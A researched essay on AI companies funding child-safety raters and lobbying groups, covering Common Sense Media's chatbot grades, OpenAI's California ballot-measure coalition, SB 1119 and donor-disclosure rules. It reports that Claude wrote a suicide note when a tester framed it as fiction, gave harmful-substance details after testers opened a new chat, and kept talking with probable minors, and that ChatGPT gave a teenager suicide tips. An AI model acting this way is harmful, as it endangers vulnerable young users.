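Claude has the best current grade of the major general-purpose chatbots in the table, and its maker, Anthropic, became a named funder of Common Sense Media six weeks after Claude received that grade. The two organizations presumably discussed money before the announcement, but neither has published when those talks began. Claude's grade therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as ChatGPT's.

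Common Sense Media's report *Claude* is critical of the chatbot. Claude refused to give detailed information about harmful substances to testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, but they could get it by opening a new chat. Claude also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story. It often kept talking after identifying a user as probably a teenager, although Anthropic restricts it to adults. The report also criticised Anthropic for keeping conversations for five years instead of 30 days, and for dropping a promise not to train more powerful models unless adequate safety measures were already in place.

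Under the current grid, a severe harm leads to at least a "high" rating even if it is unlikely. The testers must have judged these harms to be less than severe, used different rules in March, or made an exception. There are decent reasons for a lower rating. Claude gave strong support in a crisis and let users call or text a hotline from within the app, and relatively few teenagers say they use Claude. By contrast, ChatGPT is the chatbot that children mention most, and OpenAI promotes the teenage version to families. But Claude's low use by teenagers only partly justifies a lower rating, because other companies can build Claude into products for younger users.

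Anthropic probably didn't buy Claude's grade, since Claude had an even better one in 2024, long before the Institute existed. At the time, Common Sense praised Anthropic for being clear about the chatbot's principles and limits, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). A selection effect is more plausible, because a company has good reason to support an evaluator that already thinks well of its product. Claude's current grade came before the announcement, so it can't show how the Institute treats Anthropic as a declared funder, but the next grade will be better evidence.

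The reports on both chatbots show how much discretion the testers have. Common Sense criticised Claude for asking follow-up questions in most exchanges, because a teenager in crisis needs to reach a person quickly. It had made a similar complaint about ChatGPT in October 2025. A year later the Institute criticised ChatGPT for Teens because the questions had almost disappeared. The criticisms are compatible, since a safety check such as "Are you safe right now?" is different from a question meant to keep someone chatting. But the testers decide which kind to emphasise, and a company that simply cut back on questions would have addressed the first criticism and invited the second.

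### What the grades could miss

ChatGPT for Teens has the lowest possible grade, so any leniency towards OpenAI would have to appear elsewhere, perhaps in the wording, the timing or the choice of what to test next. The wording shows no sign of leniency, since it recommends keeping teenagers off OpenAI's main product, and few recommendations would be worse for the company. Leniency is easier to hide in the middle of the scale, where a small change in how likely a harm seems can move a product from "high" to "moderate".

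Funding could also make ratings too harsh. Reed cites critical ratings as proof of the group's independence, so a harsh verdict on a funder helps the Institute. A tester who worries about looking bought might be too strict with OpenAI and fairer to Google. A bad grade for a funder is therefore good evidence that the funder didn't buy praise, but weaker evidence that the grade is right.

A company may also gain from the Institute without getting a good grade. Besides rating products, the Institute writes safety standards and plans to build tests that developers can run on their own models. Common Sense Media also lobbies for laws. If a state required every chatbot to estimate users' ages and alert parents in a crisis, OpenAI could use the systems it has already built and spread their cost over a billion weekly users, while a start-up would have to build them from nothing. When OpenAI announced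 its research grant in November 2026, it noted that it had called for global standards on youth AI safety.

This is a reason to compare the Institute's standards with what its funders' products already do, but there is no evidence that any funder has shaped the standards. Free tests would also help small developers, and a requirement isn't wrong just because it suits a large company.

### What a fair test would need

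The most direct check would be to score the same conversations twice. The Institute could give its 201 crisis prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. One set of experts would score the replies knowing which company made each chatbot. Another set would see the same replies without names, logos or features such as "@study" that identify the product. The estimate of favouritism would be:

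favouritism = (named score − blind score) for funders − (named score − blind score) for other companies

Suppose experts who know which company made each product pass 80 percent of Claude's replies and 72 percent of Gemini's, while experts without that information pass 76 and 73 percent. Knowing the maker raises Claude's pass rate by four points and lowers Gemini's by one, for a total of five points of favouritism towards Claude. Both groups read the same replies, so real differences in safety between the products cancel out.

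Several experts would have to score each reply, and researchers would have to choose at random which experts see the names. Otherwise, a gap between the two groups' scores might only mean that one group was stricter. The Institute didn't measure how well its scorers agreed in the ChatGPT for Teens test, so nobody knows how large that problem is. Some experts might also recognise a chatbot from its style, and researchers could ask them to guess the maker to see how often this happens.

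Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that money caused it, because Anthropic's reputation for caution could produce the same gap. Researchers could look for a change by applying the procedure to saved conversations from before and after each company began funding the Institute. They would need to know when talks and payments began, as well as when the funding was announced.

Blind scoring would also miss any bias in which products the Institute tests, which prompts it writes and which failures it calls severe. For outsiders to check for that, the Institute would have to publish its test plans and grading rules before testing, and list any assessments it started but never released.

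## What happened when OpenAI funded a child-safety campaign in California?

In January 2026 Common Sense Media, which rates OpenAI's products, publicly joined the company in backing a California ballot measure on children and chatbots. OpenAI then paid for a coalition that sought other groups' support but mostly left the company's name out of its emails and website. At least two of the coalition's 14 listed members quit after learning of OpenAI's role. The measure never reached the ballot, but legislators built on it in SB 1119, a tougher bill that became law in September with support from OpenAI and several of the measure's critics.

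### From a veto to a joint ballot measure

In 2025 Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots unless these were "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child, for instance by encouraging self-harm, according to LAist. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation, Newsday reported. Common Sense had switched its support from a milder bill, SB 243, which child-safety advocates thought had conceded too much to the industry. Technology companies argued that AB 1064 was so broad that it could deprive children of useful tools such as AI tutors, and OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it.

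Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The next month the group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative to put similar protections to voters, and OpenAI responded with its own. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's initiative largely restated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Each provided that whichever got more "yes" votes would win, so Common Sense's could have won a majority and still lost to OpenAI's.

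On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the act's author and called it the strongest measure of its kind in the country. Steyer said that competing measures would have confused voters and that children needed protection now. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that such trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate".

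OpenAI was already a partner of Common Sense Media, and its foundation became a named funder four months later. But Common Sense had a reason to compromise regardless of these ties, because OpenAI could have spent heavily against its initiative. A company's money can therefore affect a nonprofit's politics even if the nonprofit never takes any of it. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the merged measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily...* That is nearly 30 percent of Common Sense's 2025 budget.

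The compromise is also weak evidence about whether Common Sense's ratings are fair, because a lobbyist has to judge which bill can pass as well as how ChatGPT behaves. Nine months after allying with OpenAI, the group gave ChatGPT for Teens its worst grade. That grade is evidence about the group's product testing, but it doesn't show that Steyer got a good deal in January.

### The dispute over the measure

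Other advocates thought it was a bad deal. On February 4, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), from eight technology-accountability and children's groups, sent legislators a list of objections. John Bennett runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Sacha Haworth runs Tech Oversight California.

Their first objection was to the definition of harm. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, as filed by the law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk on January 8, 2026, limits "severe harm" to "significant physical injury" from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks of severe harm. A chatbot that left a child severely depressed but physically unhurt would not have met that definition.

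This is a serious gap, but Bennett and colleagues overstated it when they wrote that the measure's child protections applied only to severe harms. Other clauses required reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders and against chatbots that foster emotional dependence. The filed text also required a company to alert parents if there was a "material risk" that a child would come to severe harm, not only if the company was certain of it, as the critics claimed.

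Common Sense Media also overstated the measure's strength, telling the public that it would stop AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The text covered romantic role play only if it included sexually explicit content or instructions to the child to engage in sexual conduct, or if it materially interfered with real-world relationships. A chatbot could still have played a 14-year-old's boyfriend if none of those conditions applied.

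The critics' second main objection was that the initiative would restrict lawsuits. Under SB 243, someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Bennett and colleagues wrote that the initiative would have left enforcement of its rules to the attorney general and barred class actions over harm to children from AI under any law. Families could presumably still have brought individual claims under other laws, but few can afford to sue a large company alone. The attorney general could have sought at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if it was wilful, compared with $25,000 under AB 1064.

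Lawmakers would also have needed a two-thirds vote to amend the measure, and any amendment would have had to further its original purposes. Bennett said this would make it difficult to respond to new dangers, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He was also troubled that Common Sense had left out its lobbying allies when it negotiated with OpenAI. He would have expected Common Sense to start with a very strong initiative and use it as leverage in the legislature.

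Common Sense didn't directly address these objections when KQED asked. The best argument for its approach is that Newsom had just vetoed the stronger bill and the compromise still added age estimation, independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children. The strength of that argument depends on what the legislature would otherwise have passed in 2026, which nobody knew in January.

The initiative lasted about a month. Fairplay (2026), in a joint statement with the campaign group Encode, said that Common Sense met its opponents in February and that by February 12 OpenAI had decided not to go ahead. But the company hadn't formally withdrawn the initiative, and in mid-March a wider coalition wrote to ask it to do so. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure was "designed to protect OpenAI, not children". The signers noted that at least seven families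 had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT, and wrote that a company with such a record "does not get to write the rules". That record is a good reason to check OpenAI's proposals closely, but it can't show whether a particular clause is good or bad.

### What the coalition told its members

The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly on March 17. OpenAI was its only funder, the San Francisco Standard reported two weeks later after interviewing groups the coalition had approached. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) summarizes the Standard's findings in detail. Zukas writes for a company that sells VPNs, which people can use to get around online age checks, so the company has a stake in age-verification laws.

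According to this summary, three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition as a political action committee on January 8, the day before the joint announcement. In February, the coalition emailed child-safety groups about the ballot measure, which it described as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of an attached flyer, where the law required it.

By March the coalition was asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" instead, and the fine print was gone, perhaps because the coalition was no longer promoting a ballot measure. Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Its emails named members of the state assembly as collaborators, but those members told the Standard they hadn't discussed any bill with the coalition.

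Two of the 14 organisations listed as members at the launch resigned after learning of OpenAI's role. A third organisation first heard of it when the Standard called. At least three of the 14 had therefore joined without knowing who was behind the coalition. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Fairplay's Josh Golin discovered the connection before joining and declined. The headline is misleading, because Wilkins describes OpenAI funding the coalition, not its members' own work. The members gave the coalition their names, and no report indicates that they got any money in return.

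### Was it a front group?

Wilkins calls the coalition a front group, meaning an organisation that is presented as independent but is created or directed by an interest it doesn't openly name. OpenAI's lawyers created the coalition and OpenAI paid for it, but the coalition's emails described a community-led effort. Tom Lyon, who studies corporate political influence at the University of Michigan, reviewed the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", or faking a grassroots campaign.

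The main evidence against the label is that OpenAI's role was on the public record. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing signed on January 22, lists the committee under an official name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". OpenAI and Common Sense had also announced their support for a measure with almost the same name as the coalition. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But viewers might have thought the company was joining an existing group, rather than one its own lawyers had set up.

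The label "front group" fits the way the coalition recruited members in March. A small charity that receives an email about child safety has little reason to search campaign filings, and the coalition could have avoided the problem by putting "funded by OpenAI" in the first line. The label doesn't fit the January alliance between OpenAI and Common Sense, since both put their names to it from the start. Common Sense's responsibility for the February emails is less clear, because they used its name but the published accounts don't establish whether it approved the wording.

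The secrecy is also separate from the quality of the policy. The Standard found the March principles vague but fairly uncontroversial, so some groups might have endorsed them even if they had known who was paying. Critics did attack the contents of the January measure, which OpenAI had backed openly. Golin's objection would have applied to either, because he doesn't want OpenAI writing the rules for how it treats children, even openly.

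Gizmodo and Zukas suggest that OpenAI had a further motive, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells age verification. More demand for age checks could help World, but the January measure didn't require anyone to buy such a product. AI companies could have estimated ages with their own software or used a signal from a phone's operating system or app store. OpenAI's more obvious interest was in the limits on lawsuits, since families were already suing it.

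### SB 1119 becomes law

After the initiative stalled, legislators took up parts of it. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1119* (2026), their analysis of the bill for a July 1 hearing, that it sought to build on the initiative's framework. The table compares the initiative with the version of the bill before the committee.

| | Parents & Kids Safe AI Act (January) | SB 1119 (version of June 25) |
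|---|---|---|
| Harms that companies must assess | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious privacy intrusions and illegal discrimination |
| Who can take a company to court under it | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation, per child |
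| Alerts to a linked parent | "In a timely manner" | Within 12 hours |
| Time limits for children | Parents can set them | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this |
| Audit reports | Confidential | Confidential |

SB 1119 met the critics' main objections on harm and lawsuits. As an ordinary bill, it also avoided the two-thirds requirement. Like the initiative, it didn't make audits public, which Bennett and colleagues had criticised, but three of the groups that signed their letter supported it anyway: Bennett's own, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. Children Now, which had also signed, and Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators made it less burdensome, and a group representing start-ups said it would cost small companies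 disproportionately more.

OpenAI broke with the trade associations. In an August 28 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) said it "strongly supports" the bill, which it presented as building on its own "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". It didn't mention that the bill, unlike the initiative, let families sue.

Newsom signed SB 1119 and 12 other bills on children's online safety on September 10, 2026, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Lecher reports that the law limits how long children can use chatbots, requires alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and allows companies to be held legally liable if they fail to act.

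OpenAI may have come to accept stronger rules, or may have wanted to avoid ones it considered worse. In February, some advocates had speculated that the company approached Common Sense because it feared a ban like Australia's on social media for under-16s. Another bill Newsom signed the same day requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features for under-16s or bar those users from their platforms. In its letter, OpenAI praised SB 1119 for recognising that "AI is not social media".

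## What funding must a nonprofit disclose, and to whom?

No general US rule requires an internet-safety nonprofit to tell the public which companies fund it. Disclosure laws often cover only particular activities, such as advertising a product, campaigning on a ballot measure or filing a court brief. For example, the coalition's ballot-measure flyer named OpenAI in the fine print because California law required it, but the coalition's later emails about policy principles didn't mention the company. A group can usually take OpenAI's money, review ChatGPT and discuss chatbots on television without disclosing the funding. The tax authorities may know about it, but they keep most donors' names confidential.

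### Tax returns

According to the accounting firm EY (2026), US charities must let anyone inspect their three most recent Form 990 returns at their offices, even if they also post the returns online. Donors' names go on an attachment, Schedule B. The public can see those names if the filer is a private foundation or a political organisation, but other nonprofits may withhold them, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024).

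A charity that withholds a donor's name must still disclose the amount of the gift, unless the amount would identify the donor, according to the IRS's *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns*. If ConnectSafely's Schedule B for 2024 showed a $200,000 gift from an unnamed donor, for example, readers couldn't tell whether it came from Meta, but they could work out that one donor had supplied about a quarter of the group's income.

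Nonprofits don't have to name every funder, even to the IRS. Donors who give less than $5,000 in a year generally don't appear on Schedule B, and many charities with broad public support can also leave out anyone who gave less than 2 percent of their contributions. Such a charity with $10 million in contributions could omit a company that gave $150,000. Schedule B also doesn't cover fees for services. ConnectSafely reported fees but no contributions for 2023, so by its own account it had no donors to list that year. If it merely relabelled the same kind of money as contributions in 2024, whether the IRS learned who had paid depended on how ConnectSafely classified the money.

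A payment is sometimes easier to find through the funder, because foundations, charities and trade associations have to list their larger grants on their own public returns. If the OpenAI Foundation paid a grant to Common Sense Media in 2026, the amount should appear on the Foundation's return for that year, though with extensions it might not file until November 2027. By then the Youth AI Safety Institute may have graded several more OpenAI products. Meta and Google, as ordinary companies, file no such public return. If one of them sponsors a nonprofit from its marketing budget, rather than through a foundation, the public may not be able to find the payment on any return.

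### Why California lost its copy of the donor list

California used to require charities to send their full Schedule B to the state's attorney general, who wanted it to investigate fraud. Two conservative nonprofits refused and sued. In July 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.

The majority started from *NAACP v. Alabama*, a 1958 case in which Alabama demanded the names of the civil rights group's members. People may stop supporting a cause if the state can find out who they are, so forcing a group to reveal its supporters can burden their freedom of association. A state may do so only if the demand serves an important purpose and is narrowly tailored to it. California's demand was not narrowly tailored. The state collected lists from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an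 investigation, when it could have asked for the list of a particular charity it suspected. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the rule imposed a "widespread burden on donors' associational rights", as quoted in Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules* (2021).

California was supposed to keep the donor lists confidential, but mistakes in the attorney general's office had put thousands of them online, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). Donors therefore had a practical reason to distrust the state's promise of confidentiality, in addition to the constitutional objection to disclosure.

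In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling endangered other disclosure rules, perhaps including those on campaign contributions, according to SCOTUSblog's *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules* (2021). But the ruling left in place the duty to file Schedule B with the IRS, Steptoe's *Supreme Court Strikes Down California Donor Disclosure Rules for Charities* notes. The IRS had already narrowed that duty in 2020, when it dropped the requirement for most nonprofits other than charities, according to the Institute for Free Speech's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

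*Bonta* concerned donor lists that only the state was meant to see, so a law making every nonprofit publish its donors would probably be even harder to defend. A narrower law might survive, such as one covering only payments from AI companies to groups that publish ratings of those companies' products. It would not affect most donors and would serve a more specific purpose than California's did, but a court would still ask whether the state could achieve that purpose in a less intrusive way.

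### When praise becomes advertising

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) are the disclosure rules most relevant to a parent reading a nonprofit's guide. They explain how the FTC applies the general ban on deceptive business practices. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser can be an organisation, and it can endorse a product, a service or a whole company.

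Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an endorser's link to the seller must be disclosed if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. Unpaid links, such as early access to a product, can count too, so the guides cover some ties that don't appear on a tax return. The disclosure must explain the nature of the link but doesn't have to give the amount.

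The disclosure must also be hard to miss, and online it must be unavoidable. The FTC considers it inadequate for an influencer to mention a sponsor only on a profile page, because people who see the posts could easily miss it. A nonprofit that mentions Meta's money only on its supporters page has much the same problem. In another FTC example, a tennis player praises an eye clinic on a talk show without revealing a contract to promote it. The player should disclose the contract during the interview, because a disclosure in the closing credits would come too late.

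Meta's launch of Instagram Teen Accounts shows how the test might apply. The announcement was promotional, and readers would have taken the National PTA's praise as the PTA's own opinion. Many presumably didn't know that Meta was a national sponsor of the PTA, and knowing might have made them trust the praise less. On these facts, the guides seem to require a disclosure that Meta didn't make. Meta could answer that the sponsorship was public and that parents expect companies to sponsor the PTA. The FTC would need evidence of what readers understood.

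The guides describe a paper company that pays a nonprofit a reasonable fee to evaluate its product and then displays the nonprofit's seal. The company doesn't have to disclose the fee, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. Under the same test, if parents came to assume that AI companies fund everyone who rates chatbots, the duty to disclose would shrink even as the funding became more common.

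Disclosure isn't enough for some practices. A website that sells higher places in its headphone rankings deceives its readers even if it admits to taking manufacturers' money, because the payments determine the result. If it takes money from some manufacturers but doesn't sell places, it should disclose the payments clearly. When an advertiser presents an organisation as expert, the organisation must also have examined the product as thoroughly as experts normally would. So if a company advertises a child-safety group's praise for its chatbot, somebody at the group should have tested the chatbot, even if the company discloses that it funds the group.

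The guides have two large gaps for internet-safety nonprofits. First, the FTC's authority mostly covers for-profit businesses, so it generally can't act against a genuine charity, though it can act against a company that uses the charity's words. Second, a review is not normally an endorsement until an advertiser uses it. In one FTC example, a film critic's review becomes an endorsement when the producer quotes it in an advertisement. If Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT a good grade on its own website, the guides probably wouldn't require OpenAI to do anything, but OpenAI would probably have to disclose the funding if it put the grade in an advertisement. Opinions about legislation, such as PROJECT ROCKIT's criticism of Australia's social media ban, are even further from product advertising.

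### Ballot measures and court briefs

California's campaign rules are stricter about naming contributors. Under the state's Political Reform Act, a committee that advertises for or against a ballot measure generally has to name in the advertisement its three largest contributors of $50,000 or more. A committee with a sponsor must include the sponsor in its official name, and its public filings list contributors and amounts. These requirements apply only when there is a candidate or measure to vote on, so the advertising rule does not cover a group that asks charities to endorse "principles" or asks legislators to pass a bill.

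Outsiders to a court case can offer arguments by filing a friend-of-the-court brief. Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure requires the filer to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether a party or its lawyer paid for it. The filer must also name anyone else, other than its own members and lawyers, who gave money specifically for the brief.

The exception for members can cover OpenAI, which belongs to FOSI. If OpenAI paid for a brief that FOSI filed in a case about another company's chatbot, Rule 29 wouldn't require FOSI to name OpenAI. If OpenAI were itself a party to the case, FOSI would have to disclose the payment for the brief, but not OpenAI's ordinary membership fee.

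Judges have tried for several years to tighten the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules* (Eid, 2026) sets out the latest version and the reasons for it. The committee recognised that a donor could evade disclosure by joining an organisation just before paying for its brief. It kept the exception for members anyway, because an organisation speaks for its members and small groups may have to "pass the hat" when a case comes up. It also decided not to require disclosure of general donations, because people give for many reasons unrelated to any brief, and naming them would burden donors while giving judges little information.

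That second reason is less convincing for a nonprofit that depends on one company. A group that gets a third of its income from Meta has a reason to avoid upsetting Meta, whatever the money is for. An earlier draft addressed this with a measure close to dependence share. It would have required disclosure if a party or its lawyer supplied at least 25 percent of an organisation's annual revenue, but the committee voted it down in April 2025, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judicial Panel Drops Donor Disclosure Provision in Amicus Brief Disclosure Rule*. The AMICUS Act, a bill in Congress, would set the threshold at 3 percent, according to *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29* (2024), an information sheet from AAJ, a trial lawyers' association. For ConnectSafely's 2024 income, 25 percent is about $196,000 and 3 percent is about $23,500, so a $100,000 gift from a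 party would have exceeded the bill's threshold but not the draft's.

The amended Rule 29 is not in force. The judiciary sent a version to the Supreme Court in autumn 2025 that would have made organisations name new members who gave more than $100 for a brief. Senior judges objected that this could discourage people from joining or contributing, and the rules committees withdrew the whole package in March 2026. In September they asked the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, to approve a revised version without that requirement. Under the new version, a brief would have to disclose whether a party has majority control of the organisation filing it, and organisations less than a year old would have to give the date they were created. The revised rule still has to pass through the Supreme Court and Congress, so it can't realistically take effect before December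 2027. A U.S. Courts timetable that lists December 1, 2026 for Rule 29 is out of date.

Neither version of Rule 29 would have helped the judge in the Utah case, who read about ConnectSafely's guide in a declaration from a Meta executive. The rule applies to briefs that outsiders file in appeals courts, not to evidence that a company's own staff give a trial court.

### Charity accounts in Britain

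British law doesn't make charities publish a full list of donors either. In England and Wales, charities with an income above £25,000 file accounts with the Charity Commission, which puts them online. The accounts break income down by type and disclose dealings with trustees and people or companies connected to them. Larger charities also describe their main restricted funds, which they can spend only on a particular purpose and which are often named after the funder. So the accounts of a charity like the IWF may show a company's grant for a specific project but combine all membership fees into one figure.

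### What journals, reporters and nonprofits expect

Medical journals ask for far more disclosure than any of these laws require. Many use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors name everyone who supported the work itself, however long ago. They also list their ties over the past 36 months to any organisation whose interests the article might affect, including grants, consulting fees, honoraria, travel, shares and seats on advisory boards. If Larry Magid wrote about Messenger Kids for one of these journals, he would have to list ConnectSafely's honorarium from Meta and its seat on Meta's advisory council, as long as they fell within that period.

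The form doesn't require amounts, and journals usually rely on authors to fill it in honestly. In research on social media, authors often fail to do so. Disclosure rules at the major science journals cover only the past three to five years. Under a three-year rule, an author whose last payment came in 2022 could declare no ties in 2026, even after a decade of funding.

Journalists' codes cover conflicts of interest among both reporters and the people they quote. The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, tells reporters to avoid conflicts of interest, disclose the ones they can't avoid and give the public as much information as possible about sources' reliability and motives. A reporter who quotes FOSI on ChatGPT should therefore mention that OpenAI is a member. The code is voluntary, and a reporter on a deadline may not know about the tie, but can find out by asking.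 The Associated Press told readers about Common Sense Media's industry funding when it covered ChatGPT for Teens.

Nonprofits' own supporter pages vary more. The Youth AI Safety Institute names its main funders but not the amounts they gave. Some American research groups, including the Brookings Institution, group donors into bands by gift size, so readers can tell a $50,000 gift from a $2 million one. The Institute for Nonprofit News expects its member newsrooms to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more a year. Like child-safety charities, these newsrooms depend on donors and need public trust, which suggests that the charities could do the same. A supporter page is most useful if it is dated and keeps past donors listed. Otherwise, a company that stopped giving last month may disappear from the page while the guide it paid for stays online.

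### Donor privacy and the public's interest in knowing

The case for privacy is strongest for individuals. When Alabama sought the NAACP's membership list, Black members who were exposed could lose their jobs or suffer worse. The danger is usually smaller today, but an OpenAI engineer who gives $6,000 to a group that campaigns against the company might still reasonably want to stay anonymous. A rule that exposed the engineer would hurt the company's critics more than its supporters. The Supreme Court again considered the deterrent effect of disclosure in April 2026, in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, which Eid cites alongside *Bonta*.

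Opponents of disclosure also worry that people will attack the donor instead of answering the argument. The National Taxpayers Union's *US Courts Withdraw Disastrous Donor Privacy Rule Change for Amicus Filers* adds that campaign-finance law is a poor model for court briefs, because giving money to a candidate is different from discussing the law with a judge. This is a fair point about legal arguments, which judges can check for themselves, but it is weaker for a safety rating. A parent can't rerun 4,000 test prompts and has to rely partly on the rater's judgement, so it helps to know who funds the rater.

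Few of the arguments for donor privacy apply to a large company that funds a reviewer of its own product. Nobody is likely to threaten Google for sponsoring a lesson on passwords, and companies often announce such gifts because they want the credit. The case for keeping the amounts private is stronger, because a nonprofit that reveals one sponsor's fee may find it harder to negotiate a higher one with the next. Publishing ranges rather than exact amounts would solve most of that problem.

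A reasonable compromise would be for nonprofits to name every corporate donor whose products or legal interests they comment on, and leave unrelated individual donors anonymous. They should also name individual donors with a large stake in such a company, since a chief executive could otherwise give personally to avoid disclosure. The same rule should cover trade associations and company-controlled foundations, because a company could donate through them instead. Nonprofits can adopt this policy voluntarily without raising the constitutional problems in *Bonta*.

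### Judging a disclosure

Five questions are enough to judge most disclosures. Suppose an invented charity, Harbor Kids Online, publishes a guide to ChatGPT after taking money from OpenAI. It might write "We thank the technology companies whose generous support makes our work possible" on its "About us" page, or "OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave us $120,000 in 2026, about 15 percent of our income" at the top of the guide.

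| Question | "About us" page | Top of the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the funder? | No | Yes, OpenAI |
| Does it give the amount or the dependence share? | No | Yes, both |
| Does it state the period? | No | Yes, 2026 |
| Does it identify the affected product? | No | Yes, ChatGPT |
| Does it appear at the point of claim? | No | Yes |

Naming the funder and placing the disclosure beside the advice matter most. A parent who sees OpenAI's name there can look up or ask for the rest, but an exact figure doesn't help a parent who never opens the page it's on. The Youth AI Safety Institute puts its disclosure in the right place, within its verdict on ChatGPT for Teens, but says only that some of its money comes from the makers of some products it evaluates. Adding "including the OpenAI Foundation" would tell readers that ChatGPT for Teens is one of those products.

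Even the full sentence omits Harbor Kids Online's other industry funding, whether OpenAI read the guide before publication, and whether the charity has applied for another grant. If Google and Meta supplied another 40 percent of the charity's income, its dependence share for the industry would be 55 percent, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's 15 percent would think the group much freer to criticise AI companies than it was. A written guide has room for these details, but in a television interview the director could just say "OpenAI is one of our funders" before discussing ChatGPT and leave the figures for the website.

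## Does disclosure help readers judge advice?

A clear disclosure at the top of a guide helps only parents who know how to use it, and experiments suggest that many people don't. After learning that an adviser gains from misleading them, people may still rely on the advice too much, feel awkward about ignoring it, or dismiss good evidence. Disclosure can also make the advice worse. Disclosure has worked best when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, because many did so rather than disclose it.

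### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students guess how much money was in a jar of coins. The details here come from Cain's dissertation of the same name. The 147 students worked through six jars, which held $18.16 on average. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. "Advisers" examined the jar closely and sent an estimator an anonymous suggestion.

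Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. About half of the latter advisers' estimators learned of this incentive from a note in large bold type under the advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
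| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Distance between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a change that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Estimators made larger errors and earned less, while advisers earned more, though the differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

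The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but only by luck. Most people underestimated the value of the jars, so inflated advice pulled the average up towards the true value. Individual guesses were still further off. Because an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer, the experiment is a poor test of whether discounting helps.

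Cain describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had real information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average, compared with $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed one. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly this time, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

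### Why a warning can backfire
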